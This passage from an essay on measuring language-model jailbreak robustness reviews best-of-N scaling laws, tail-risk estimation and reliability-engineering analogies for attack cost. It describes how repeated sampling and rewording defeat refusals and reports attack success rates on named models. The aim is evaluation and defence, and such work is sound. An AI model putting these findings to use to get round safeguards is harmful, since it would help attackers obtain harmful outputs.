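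They trace the error to three causes. The first is random variation in the ten highest scores, which affects every model and tends to push the forecast up. The second is a tail that curves instead of following a straight line. The forecast comes out too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. The third, which matters most for safety, is a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is of that kind, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts from users will include about a hundred. The line then describes the ordinary prompts accurately but provides no information about the dangerous ones.

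Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail is straight enough to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. A version without their usual precautions also improved the forecast, but it made the model easier to break, raising the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

A similar lesson came earlier from image classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a score called CLEVER, which estimates how much an attacker must change an image to make a classifier mislabel it. If the classifier scores the correct label 10 points above a rival, and that lead can fall by at most 2 points per unit of change, the attacker needs at least 5 units. To estimate the steepest possible fall, the method samples random points around the image in batches, records the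 steepest slope in each batch, and fits a Weibull-type distribution to those maxima. It uses the upper limit of the fitted distribution as its estimate of the true maximum slope.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Some classifiers are almost flat at nearly every point and drop sharply in a few places, a condition called gradient masking. Random points then have gentle slopes, so the fitted maximum slope is too low and the classifier gets a score for robustness that it doesn't have. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded with a version that replaces certain slope-hiding steps with smooth approximations before measuring. That deals with a known form of masking, but Goodfellow's general objection still holds, because extreme-value theory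 extrapolates from the sampled slopes, which don't reflect a sharp drop far from every sampled point.

### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also make many attempts at a single request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. But in 2024 two groups, one studying mathematics problems and the other jailbreaks, found that the average failure rate across many tasks fell much more slowly, with the negative logarithm of the average success rate falling as a power of N.

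Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Suppose one request breaks in 10% of attempts and another in 0.1%. After 50 attempts, the easy one has almost certainly broken, while the hard one has only a 5% chance of having broken. Almost all further increase in the average success rate then comes from the hard request. With many requests of varying difficulty, the easier ones tend to break first and the average rises slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate after N attempts falls as N^(−b) when the distribution of p, the chance that a single attempt breaks a given request, behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. In the jailbreak data, one model, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail of nearly unbreakable requests, and the attack success rate against it rose faster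 than any power law.

This is the same kind of mathematics as the Weibull minimum, since a power law at the edge of a distribution becomes a power law in the number of attempts. But the average success rate after many attempts depends on the hardest requests, which are at the opposite edge from the easy ones that the cheapest attack depends on.

Evaluators would like to predict that rate without making all the attempts. Drawing a straight line through the logarithms is unreliable, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such lines often predict success rates above 100%. A better approach is to estimate how p varies between requests. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a power law from the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026),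 in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the idea into a forecasting tool. Under their model, the success rate after N attempts is approximately

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In practice they measure the rate after a small number of attempts n and scale up the failures that remain:

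1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α.

They tested three attacks on two models, with two automated judges of success and 159 harmful requests. They used a Beta model to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from the results of 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative is to assume that each request's observed success rate is its true rate. Its average error was 12.04 points, because it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the Beta model predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%, while the actual rate was 92.6%.

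The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. The remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates. The model also assumes every request breaks eventually, so Feng and colleagues add a version in which a share π never does, and the success rate levels off at 1 − π.

Turned round, the formula gives a measure that they call Budget@τ, the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate τ:

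N ≈ n · [(1 − ASR(n))/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

Suppose 60% of requests have broken after 100 attempts. To reach 95%, the failures must shrink eightfold, from 40% to 5%. This takes a total of 800 attempts if α is 1 and 6,400 if α is 0.5. A small α means that many requests are hard to break, so the success rate rises slowly (the paper's commentary on the formula reverses this). For a 95% target, Feng and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Those are good predictions, but they were based on 200 attempts per request, so they required little extrapolation.

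Budget@τ is a percentile of the number of attempts needed to break a request. At 95%, it describes an attacker who wants nearly all the requests answered, including the hardest. A defender worried about the requests that break most easily would set τ at 5% or less, and would seldom need a forecast. For the attack on GPT-4.1-mini just mentioned, the fitted parameters imply that about 15% of requests break on the first attempt, so Budget@5% is one attempt.

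Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

### Polynomial or exponential

Whether the remaining failures keep shrinking slowly or suddenly collapse makes a large difference to a defender. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, give a condition that separates the two cases. Their theorem puts the share of failures after k attempts at roughly

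C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk).

The constant μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the slow power law remains. If even the safest request has some fixed chance of breaking, μ is positive and the exponential soon dominates.

A small shift can have this effect. Suppose the chance that a single attempt succeeds varies evenly between 0% and 20% across requests. After 1,000 attempts on each request, about 0.5% of requests remain unbroken. If every request's chance were one percentage point higher, only about one in five million would remain unbroken.

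In the experiments, repeated attempts alone followed the slow law, while attacks that pushed the model harder towards unsafe answers could produce the exponential one. Under attack, a stronger GPT model still followed the slow law, but the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed power law and the Beta distribution. He argues that the exponent rises as attempts accumulate, and in his data it went from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. He replaces the Beta distribution with one close to a log-normal, which has fewer nearly unbreakable requests. Fitted on up to 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000, his distribution predicted the share of requests still unbroken to within about 23% on two Qwen models. The Beta distribution was off by about 66% on one and 95% on the other.

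Biroli attributes the exponential collapse to the size of the test set. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the others have broken, the curve follows that one request down exponentially. When he drew subsets of different sizes from his 400 requests, the collapse came later in the larger ones, as expected if the list is responsible. This is good evidence about his own data, but he attacked mainly by adding random noise, and his theory excludes attacks that improve step by step, including those behind Halder and colleagues' exponential results. The collapse they observed could still be real for strong attacks on weak models. An evaluator could check by adding more requests and seeing whether the collapse comes later.

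Biroli finds that the ranking of two models with the same average difficulty can depend on how many attempts an attacker makes. The model whose requests vary more in difficulty is weaker against few attempts, because some requests are easy, and stronger against many, because some are very hard. A developer who trains for a good score at 10,000 attempts might therefore accept more breaks that take only a few attempts.

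### Failures once in ten thousand answers

Even an attacker who uses no technique can sometimes get a model to comply by repeating a request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models, 10,000 times each.

| Model | Harmful when giving its single likeliest answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 answers |
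|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the usual test. With repeated sampling, Llama fails on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but after about 1,000 answers per request it has failed on more.

Finding this out by sampling ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They altered each model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model produces a certain answer a thousand times as often as the original does, each occurrence of that answer counts as one thousandth.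 The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

Because the estimates took little compute, they could also measure how much the wording matters. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the riskiest rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, which cuts the expected number of attempts from about a million to about five. Rewording a request may therefore succeed much sooner than repeating it.

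They predict the worst case among new queries by applying the minimum-of-n formula to the maximum instead. If a share G of queries has a risk of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ is 1 − G^n. Their predictions matched the results on held-out queries well. But the test was easy, because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so almost every "unseen" query was a variant of one they had already measured. They also took G directly from the evaluation set. If no query in that set exceeds τ, the predicted chance is zero however large n is, whereas the line that Jones and colleagues fit can predict risks higher than any in the sample.

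### Dependent trials and attackers who learn

All these forecasts rest on independent trials from a fixed distribution, and attackers need not oblige.

Attempts are not independent when they share something, such as the same request. Three models can each break in 2% of single attempts yet differ widely over 100 attempts at one request. In the first, every request has the same 2% chance of success on each attempt, so 100 attempts succeed 87% of the time. In the second, 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so 100 attempts still succeed only 2% of the time. In the third, the chance varies across requests according to a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, and 100 attempts succeed 27% of the time. Treating repeated attempts at one request as independent draws from the pooled curve therefore exaggerates how fast the cheapest attack falls. Account closures and quick fixes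 slow the fall further.

A change in the distribution is more dangerous because it can work in the attacker's favour. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be nearly identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if n is large enough. A test set that closely resembles real use on average may be useless for predicting the worst case. The distribution also changes as the technology advances. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which covers more than 500 pairings of attacking and target models, finds that more capable models make better attackers. A cost curve measured with last year's attacking model may understate what this year's model can do at the same cost.

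The formula no longer holds when attackers learn, because each trial then has its own cost curve. The chance that no trial succeeds at cost c or less becomes the product (1 − F₁(c))(1 − F₂(c))…(1 − Fₙ(c)). If every trial has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at cost c or less, a hundred trials give a 9.5% chance of at least one such success. If the chance instead starts at 0.1% and is multiplied by 1.05 after each trial, it reaches 12.5% by the hundredth, and the chance of at least one success is 93%. The adaptive attacks that defeated most of the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues use this kind of learning.

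An evaluator can sometimes forecast an attack's success even when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four families of automated attack, including one that refines its own prompts, and describes the success of all four with a simple curve that rises with computation and then levels off. An evaluator could fit such a curve to an attack program that learns within a run, but could not extrapolate it to a person who thinks of an entirely new strategy, because the earlier trials contain no successes of that kind.

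## What reliability engineering reports besides the mean

Engineers who make bearings, bridges and aircraft also need to summarize quantities that vary widely, such as how long a part lasts or how much load it can carry, and they seldom rely on the mean alone.

### Mean life and B10 life

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average life of a product that isn't repaired. It corresponds to mean attack cost, with hours of use in place of money. The hazard rate, which is the rate at which surviving units fail, shows how the risk of failure changes with age. A hazard rate of 0.1% per hour means that about one in a thousand surviving units fails in the next hour. For many products, the rate is high at first because of manufacturing defects, then low and steady for years, and high again once parts wear out.

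With a constant hazard rate, the share of units still working at age t is exp(−t/M), where M is the mean life. At t = M the share is 1/e, or about 37%, so 63% of units fail before they reach the mean. Hard disk makers often quote a mean time to failure (MTTF) of a million hours, or about 114 years. This means that slightly under 1% of disks fail each year while the hazard rate is constant, although no disk lasts 114 years.

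A buyer who wants to know about early failures can ask for the B10 life, the age by which 10% of units have failed. Products with the same mean life can have very different B10 lives. Reliability engineers often describe lifetimes with a Weibull distribution, in which the share still working at age t is exp(−(t/η)^β). The scale η stretches the curve, and the shape β determines whether the hazard rate falls, stays constant or rises with age. All three products below have a mean life of 1,000 hours.

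| Shape β | Hazard rate | Fail before the mean | B10 life | Age by which 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | 76% | 5.6 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1 | constant | 63% | 105 hours | 10 hours |
| 3 | rises | 51% | 529 hours | 242 hours |

If these were attack costs with a mean of $1,000, one trial in ten would succeed within about $5.55, $105 or $529 for shapes of 0.5, 1 and 3 respectively. The shape also determines whether free restarts lower the attacker's cost. With a shape of 1, the hazard rate is constant, so a new trial is as promising as an old one and restarting changes nothing. With a shape of 3, restarting throws away progress. With a shape of 0.5, an attacker who stops every trial at $5.55 pays an average of about $52 per success, if chance alone causes the spread in costs.

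### Design values in the low tail

Under European building codes, structural engineers design a concrete beam from the 5th percentile of the concrete's strength, called the characteristic strength, rather than the average, because about half of all concrete is weaker than average. For one common grade, the characteristic strength is 30 megapascals (MPa) and the assumed mean is 38. Engineers then normally divide the 30 by a safety factor of 1.5 and design for 20.

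Under this rule, if two concretes have the same mean strength, the less variable one gets the higher rating. A less variable concrete can also get a higher rating than one with a higher mean. Suppose one supplier's concrete has a mean strength of 38 MPa and a standard deviation of 5 MPa, and another's has a mean of 42 MPa and a standard deviation of 10 MPa. If the strengths of both are normally distributed, the 5th percentiles are about 30 MPa and 26 MPa, so the first concrete gets the higher rating.

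Aircraft designers use two standard values for the strength of a material. At least 99% of the material is stronger than the A-basis value and at least 90% is stronger than the B-basis value, each with 95% confidence. American airworthiness rules require the stricter A-basis where the failure of a single member would destroy the component, and allow the B-basis where other members can take over the load. The choice of percentile therefore depends on what happens after a failure. Choosing a percentile of attack cost also requires a reason from outside the distribution itself.

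The 95% confidence protects against an unlucky sample. For example, ten specimens of an alloy might have a mean strength of 500 MPa and a standard deviation of 20. If a bell-shaped population had exactly that mean and standard deviation, its 1st percentile would be about 453 MPa. With only ten specimens, the A-basis value is about 420 MPa, and further tests with the same mean and spread would raise it towards 453. A manufacturer who tests less gets a lower rating, whereas a model rated by its minimum observed attack cost tends to look more robust when it is tested less.

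An evaluator could report attack costs the same way, but would need many trials to be confident about such low percentiles. Model B breaks for $1 in 2% of trials and for $200 in the rest, so its A-basis value is $1. With enough trials, its B-basis value is $200, because less than a tenth of the trials end in a $1 break.

### The weakest link

The Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull used his distribution in 1939 to explain why large pieces of a brittle material tend to be weaker than small ones. He compared the material to a chain, which holds a load only if every link does. If each link breaks under a load x with probability P(x), independently of the others, a chain of n links holds with probability (1 − P(x))^n. The same formula applies to the lowest cost among n attack trials, with trials in place of links.

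If link strength follows a Weibull distribution with shape m, lengthening the chain from one link to n multiplies its typical strength by n^(−1/m). A chain of a thousand links is half as strong as a single link if m = 10, but only 13% weaker if the links are very consistent, with m = 50. An engineer can't predict this loss from the mean strength of a link alone.

The different ways to attack an AI model, such as through different languages, file types and connected tools, are like links in a chain if an attacker can choose among them. Adding another can lower the minimum attack cost but can't raise it, as long as the existing ones stay the same. The comparison doesn't fit layered safeguards, such as a model's own refusals combined with a separate filter, because an attacker has to defeat every layer rather than just one.

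### Effort in place of time

In the early 1990s, a group of British researchers tried to measure computer security the way engineers measure reliability. At the time, the US government's Orange Book rated computer systems by their built-in safeguards. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) objected in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* that such ratings didn't show whether one system would resist attack better than another.

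Reliability engineers count failures over time, but even a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, hours, skill and practice on a different system. Effort also covers attacks in which duration is irrelevant, such as bribery, where the chance of success depends on the size of the bribe.

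If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the reliability formulas become

R(e) = P(E > e) and h(e) = f(e)/R(e).

R(e) is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e, or 1 − F(e) in terms of the cost curve. The hazard rate h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the slope of F, is the chance of a breach per unit of further effort once the system has withstood e. The group counted only the first breach through each vulnerability, because later ones may take almost no effort. Evaluators of AI models must likewise decide whether to count a hundred variants of one jailbreak as a hundred successes.

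To know the chance of a breach this year, an owner needs to know both how well the system resists a given amount of effort and how much effort attackers will make. Littlewood and colleagues treated these as separate questions because they regarded resistance to a given effort as a property of the system, while the amount of effort depends on the system's surroundings.

It is unclear whether the hazard rate rises or falls during an attack. The attacker's chance of success may fall as he goes on because he tries his best ideas first, or rise because he learns from failures. These effects might cancel out and leave the rate roughly constant. An attacker whose rate falls because he has used up his best ideas has no reason to restart.

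If the hazard rate is constant and attackers act independently, the chance of no breach is exp(−λ(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)), where λ is the hazard rate and eᵢ is the effort of attacker i. Only the total effort matters, so a thousand attackers with $10 each are as dangerous as one with $10,000. Littlewood and colleagues questioned whether this is reasonable, and it clearly isn't for some models, such as Model A, which costs between $80 and $120 to break. The thousand attackers would never break it unless they pooled their money, but the single attacker would need at most $120.

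They also considered that R(e) might never fall to zero, so that some attacks would fail however much effort went into them. The mean effort would then be infinite, although a low percentile could still be small.

### Mean effort to failure

A group at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse built software to calculate such a mean. *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche, 1996) compares a computer network to a maze. Each room stands for a set of privileges, such as those of one user, and each locked door stands for a weakness that lets someone gain the privileges in the next room. The attacker sees only the doors of rooms he has already reached. Each lock has a constant hazard rate λ, so breaking it takes a mean effort of 1/λ.

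Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, called the mean effort to reach a target the mean effort to security failure (METF), by analogy with mean time to failure. On a single route, METF is the sum of the mean efforts for its doors. With several routes it depends on how the attacker chooses, and they compared three assumptions:

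- An attacker who knows the whole maze takes the route with the lowest mean effort.
- An attacker with a memory keeps trying every door he has seen.
- A memoryless attacker tries only the doors of the room he is in, and never turns back.

Suppose the only route into a system has two doors, each with a mean effort of 10, so the mean effort to failure (METF) is 20. A new weakness opens a second route, whose first door has a mean effort of 10 and whose second has a mean effort of 1,000. By the formulas of Ortalo and colleagues, METF stays at 20 for the attacker who knows the maze and falls to 19.8 for the one with a memory. It rises to 510 for the memoryless attacker, who takes the second route half the time and gets stuck at the harder door. By that measure, the extra weakness makes the system about 25 times as secure. An average over attack strategies has the same fault, because it can rise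 when attackers gain a new option.

The formulas also add the hazard rates of all the locks an attacker is working on. This is correct for time if he can work on several locks at once, but wrong for money. If two locks each cost $10 on average to open, an attacker who divides his spending between them still spends $10 on average before either one opens, but the formula gives $5.

Ortalo and colleagues monitored a network of more than a hundred workstations and about 700 users every day for 13 months, ending in July 1996. They calculated the effort needed to reach two targets, the full-access administrator account and the administrators' shared group. The lowest-effort route changed only three times across both targets, so they considered it too insensitive for daily monitoring. Mean effort to failure (METF) for the attacker with a memory behaved most plausibly, but their software couldn't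 calculate it when there were many routes. METF for the memoryless attacker rose after one badly protected file opened a route through nearly every user's account.

In March 1996 a very easy route to the administrator account appeared. For some time afterwards, the mean effort to security failure (METF) for the attacker with a memory was almost equal to the expected effort on that route alone. In this case, the mean and the minimum therefore nearly matched when the system was at its weakest. However, both were calculated from expected efforts, so neither measured how often an attacker might succeed by luck with much less effort.

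The effort figures were partly guesswork. The researchers gave each weakness one of four success rates, from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and called their choices "rather arbitrary". They mainly wanted to see whether one system was getting better or worse. A rough scale can be enough for that, but not for ranking two AI models whose costs differ by less than a factor of ten.

### The intrusion experiments

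Measuring the effort an attack takes required real attackers. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The researchers wanted 10 to 15 people and chose final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. The students had similar expertise, which made it easier to compare their efforts.

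The target was a network of 22 Sun workstations and a file server that other people were using as normal. Every student attacker had an ordinary user account, and Olovsson and colleagues added no weaknesses to the system. The students reported their activities and motives while an experimenter monitored the system. One aim of the experiment was to find out how to combine time, skill and other resources into one measure of effort.

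In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. They expected an attacker's chance of success to be small during the learning phase, considerably higher during the standard phase, and small again when the attacker had to innovate. Their companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach in the learning phase mostly to luck.

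The times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, so the hazard rate was constant. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply to security. If attack costs always followed this distribution, the 10th percentile would always be 10.5% of the mean and the 1st percentile 1% of it, so the mean and every percentile would rank models in the same order.

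But the finding covers only one of the three phases. Over a whole attack, the hazard rate would start low, rise and then fall again. The attackers were also students, and an experienced intruder might have approached the systems differently. In the UK AI Security Institute's work on AI models, the break that took 10 minutes with a public weakness and the one that took 7 hours with a new attack look like different phases. A constant hazard rate for the first kind of attack is weak evidence about the second, which may be the only kind that works on a well-defended model.

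Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen, in *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, describe hazard rates that change over time as normal in security. One of their examples is an access-control program that someone may have secretly replaced with a malicious version. Each version has a constant hazard rate, but an owner who doesn't know which one he has faces a mixture of the two, whose hazard rate falls over time.

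Model B would behave this way if its costs varied a little more. Suppose that 2% of requests have a mean cost of $1 and the rest a mean cost of $200, each with a constant hazard rate. The overall hazard rate starts at about 2.5% per dollar and drops to about 0.5% within $10, even though the model hasn't become any harder to break. The rate drops because nearly all the weak requests have broken by then, which leaves the harder ones.

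Jonsson and colleagues also proposed a separate figure for each kind of failure. Their example unit runs for about 1,400 hours on average before it fails. In 86% of failures it stops giving out information, and in the other 14% it reveals secrets to everyone. They divide the mean life by each probability, which gives about 1,630 hours per shutdown and 10,000 hours per leak. Expected cost per success is calculated the same way, so an evaluator could report separate costs for serious and trivial jailbreaks, which a single mean would combine.

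### Later criticism

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel reviewed much of the work on measuring security between 1981 and 2008. He classified the methods by what they measured, what they assumed and how their inventors had tested them, and found that the validity of most was still "strikingly unclear". Ortalo and colleagues in the French group had described this difficulty earlier, writing that real attacks were too rare for anyone to check their measures against actual success rates.

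In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a post on his blog Shostack + Friends, Adam Shostack replied that Verendel was testing too broad a claim. He argued that nobody can represent "health" correctly with a number either, but doctors measure many useful aspects of it. That seems right, and attack cost is a much narrower quantity than security. But researchers need to check even a narrow measure against results, and they had rarely managed to.

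Part of that check is easier for AI models, because evaluators can attack the same model thousands of times and test whether the costs of a given attack follow an exponential or Weibull distribution. Evaluators can't use those trials to check a forecast about attacks that nobody has tried.

Other engineers used mean times both before and after Verendel's review. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) used a component's known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill to estimate the expected time to break into it, and applied the model to an industrial control system. *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt) has since updated the measure for such systems. An expected time for each skill level is better than a single mean for everyone, because it doesn't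 average a few experts together with many amateurs. It still doesn't show the lucky or unusually quick attacks within each level.

### Where the analogy breaks down

An attacker looks for weak points and tries another method when one is blocked, whereas storms neither target a building's weakest beam nor change when a builder strengthens it. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that all attacks could be listed beforehand, even in principle, since an attacker's job is sometimes to invent one that nobody has thought of.

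They weren't sure that this makes attackers fundamentally different from nature. Machines also fail under conditions that their designers could have foreseen but didn't, and to an owner both these conditions and attacks look like unexpected inputs. The similarity is real for a casual attacker who tries whatever comes to hand, but much weaker for one who studies the target, because unlike nature he makes the rare dangerous input more likely.

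Reliability calculations often assume that parts fail independently, but engineers know that this assumption can cause large errors. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures instead come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a flood, both fail about one time in 925.

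Almost every failure in copies of an AI model has a shared cause. Suppose a thousand companies run the same model, and there is a 1% chance that someone publishes a universal jailbreak for it this year. The expected number of vulnerable companies is ten, the same as if each had its own model with an independent 1% chance. But the actual number would almost always be below 25 with separate models, while with one shared model it is either zero or a thousand. Once the jailbreak is public, a higher average attack cost for individual copies doesn't protect the companies running them.

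The largest difference is what the sample represents. A metallurgist breaks specimens from the same production process as the parts that will fly, so an A-basis value describes those parts. An evaluator samples attacks from his own methods, and real attackers may use others. He can be 95% confident that 99% of trials with one attack program cost more than $50 and still not know what trials with another program would cost, because the confidence level accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for sampling the wrong population.

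Structural engineers allow for some unknowns with a safety factor, such as 1.5 for concrete. They can base it on long experience of how far real buildings fall short of laboratory tests. Evaluators of AI models have little such experience, and the gap between tests and real use can be far larger. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, rewording one request cut the expected number of attempts from about a million to about five. A safety factor large enough to cover such a drop would make almost any measured number of attempts useless.

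Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems that needed only modest security, because attempts to verify extremely high software reliability had been notably unsuccessful and only modest systems would produce enough breaches to study. Evaluators of the strongest AI models have the same problem. FAR.AI's prepared attacks produced dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for the strongest models, so reliability engineering methods have more data on Grok 4.5, the weaker model.

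## Which statistic fits which attacker

The choice of statistic doesn't affect how two models rank if one's cost curve lies below the other's at every budget. A smaller share of trials succeeds against the model with the lower curve whatever the attacker spends, so its attack cost is at least as high at every percentile. Its mean cost is also higher, because the mean equals the area above the cost curve, which is the integral of 1 − F(c) over all costs c. Free restarts don't change the order, since the attacker still spends less against the other model under any rule for giving up on a trial.

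The dispute is about models whose curves cross. Researchers on image classifiers met the same problem when they compared models at a single perturbation size. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argue that such comparisons miss properties that only the whole curve shows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had proposed plotting the whole curve and examined how the result depends on the way perturbation size is measured. Comparisons of attack cost similarly depend on the unit. One model's curve may lie below another's when cost is measured in queries, but if its developer charges a tenth as much per query, the curves may cross or change places when cost is measured in dollars.

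### A simple model of harm

Suppose N attackers each run one trial with a budget of b. The expected number of successes is N × F(b). If the attackers succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − F(b))^N. The formula for the expected number holds even without independence, for instance when all the attackers copy the same trick.

Model A costs between $80 and $120 to break, and model B costs $1 in 2% of trials and $200 in the rest. A thousand casual attackers with $1 each would never break A but would break B 20 times on average. A single attacker with $150 who can't restart always breaks A but breaks B only 2% of the time. If he can restart after spending each dollar, and chance alone decides which trials are cheap, he breaks B 95% of the time.

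Real attackers have different budgets, so the expected number of successes is N times the average of F(b) over all attackers. The table below gives the result for a mixed population of 1,110 attackers.

| Attackers | Successes on A | Successes on B, one trial each | Successes on B, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with $1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 with $50 | 0 | 2 | 64 |
| 10 with $150 | 10 | 0.2 | 9.5 |
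| Total | 10 | 22.2 | about 93 |

A is safer here, but B would be safer against a population with more money. Without restarts, an attacker with $150 has 0.98 more expected successes against A than against B, while an attacker with $1 to $80 has 0.02 more against B. B is therefore safer only if there are fewer than 49 of these smaller attackers for each attacker with $150. If attackers can restart, B loses most of its advantage against those with $150, and even attackers with $1 make A safer once there are more than about 2.4 of them for each attacker with $150.

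Every summary figure is right for some population of attackers. A success rate at $50 is right if everyone has $50. The mean is right if budgets are spread evenly. When they range evenly from zero to some maximum M, the average success rate is

1 − E[min(C, M)] / M,

where C is the cost of a trial, and E[min(C, M)] is the mean cost when the attacker stops every trial at M. With M at $200, that gives 50% for A and 2% for B, in line with their means of $100 and $196. An evaluator who ranks A and B by mean cost is therefore weighing them as if there were as many attackers with $190 to $200 as with $0 to $10. That seems unlikely for almost any real population.

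The discounted success rate in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* also implies an assumption about the attacker population. It counts a success on the last permitted query as 80% of a success on the first. The harm model would assign the same weight if 80% of attackers were willing to use all their permitted queries. That might be true of some attacker populations, but the 20% discount is not based on a count of attackers.

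### Matching attackers and statistics

| Attacker | Most useful statistic | What else the defender needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Many casual users | Success rate at a very small budget | How many there are |
| A business attacking at volume | Expected cost per success at the best cutoff | What a success is worth, and how long a jailbreak lasts |
| One determined attacker with one target | Success rate on that target by the best method within his whole budget | His budget |
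| An attacker with few tries before a ban | Success rate within those tries | How quickly the developer detects attacks |
| A finder who publishes | Cost of the first reusable jailbreak that anyone finds | Time until a fix works |
| An attacker who can switch models | Lowest cost among the models that can help him | Which models those are |

Casual users try something easy and leave if it fails. Google has seen people get round its safeguards by posing as students or researchers, which costs almost nothing. For this group, the mean and the median are nearly irrelevant, and even B's 5th percentile doesn't show that 20 out of a thousand people with $1 each would succeed. Reporting the success rate at $1 is simpler.

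Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, has argued that the worst case is the wrong standard for ordinary internet users. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), he points out that two billion users can't each face a persistent attacker who tries everything. Even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, and most people who neglect security escape harm. This argument works well for a small shop's chatbot, which a determined attacker will probably never visit. It works much less well for a leading AI model, because there are only a few and every attacker in the world can reach them.

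The profit of a business that attacks at volume depends on averages. Herley writes the condition for profit as E{G} − C > 0, where G is the gain from an attack and C its cost. The gain is averaged over all attacks, including failures, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of an attacker who guesses bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. This may open an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost far more than the attacker would gain. A few cheap successes don't make the attacks profitable overall, so the minimum cost overstates the danger from this kind of attacker. Expected cost per success is the right figure, provided the evaluator uses the best cutoff. With free restarts, it is $50 for B and about $100 for A.

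The attacker's gain may also be smaller than it looks. According to Herley, stolen bank passwords sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar because banks could reverse most of the transfers. Similarly, a forbidden answer from an AI model is less useful to an attacker who can't tell whether it is correct.

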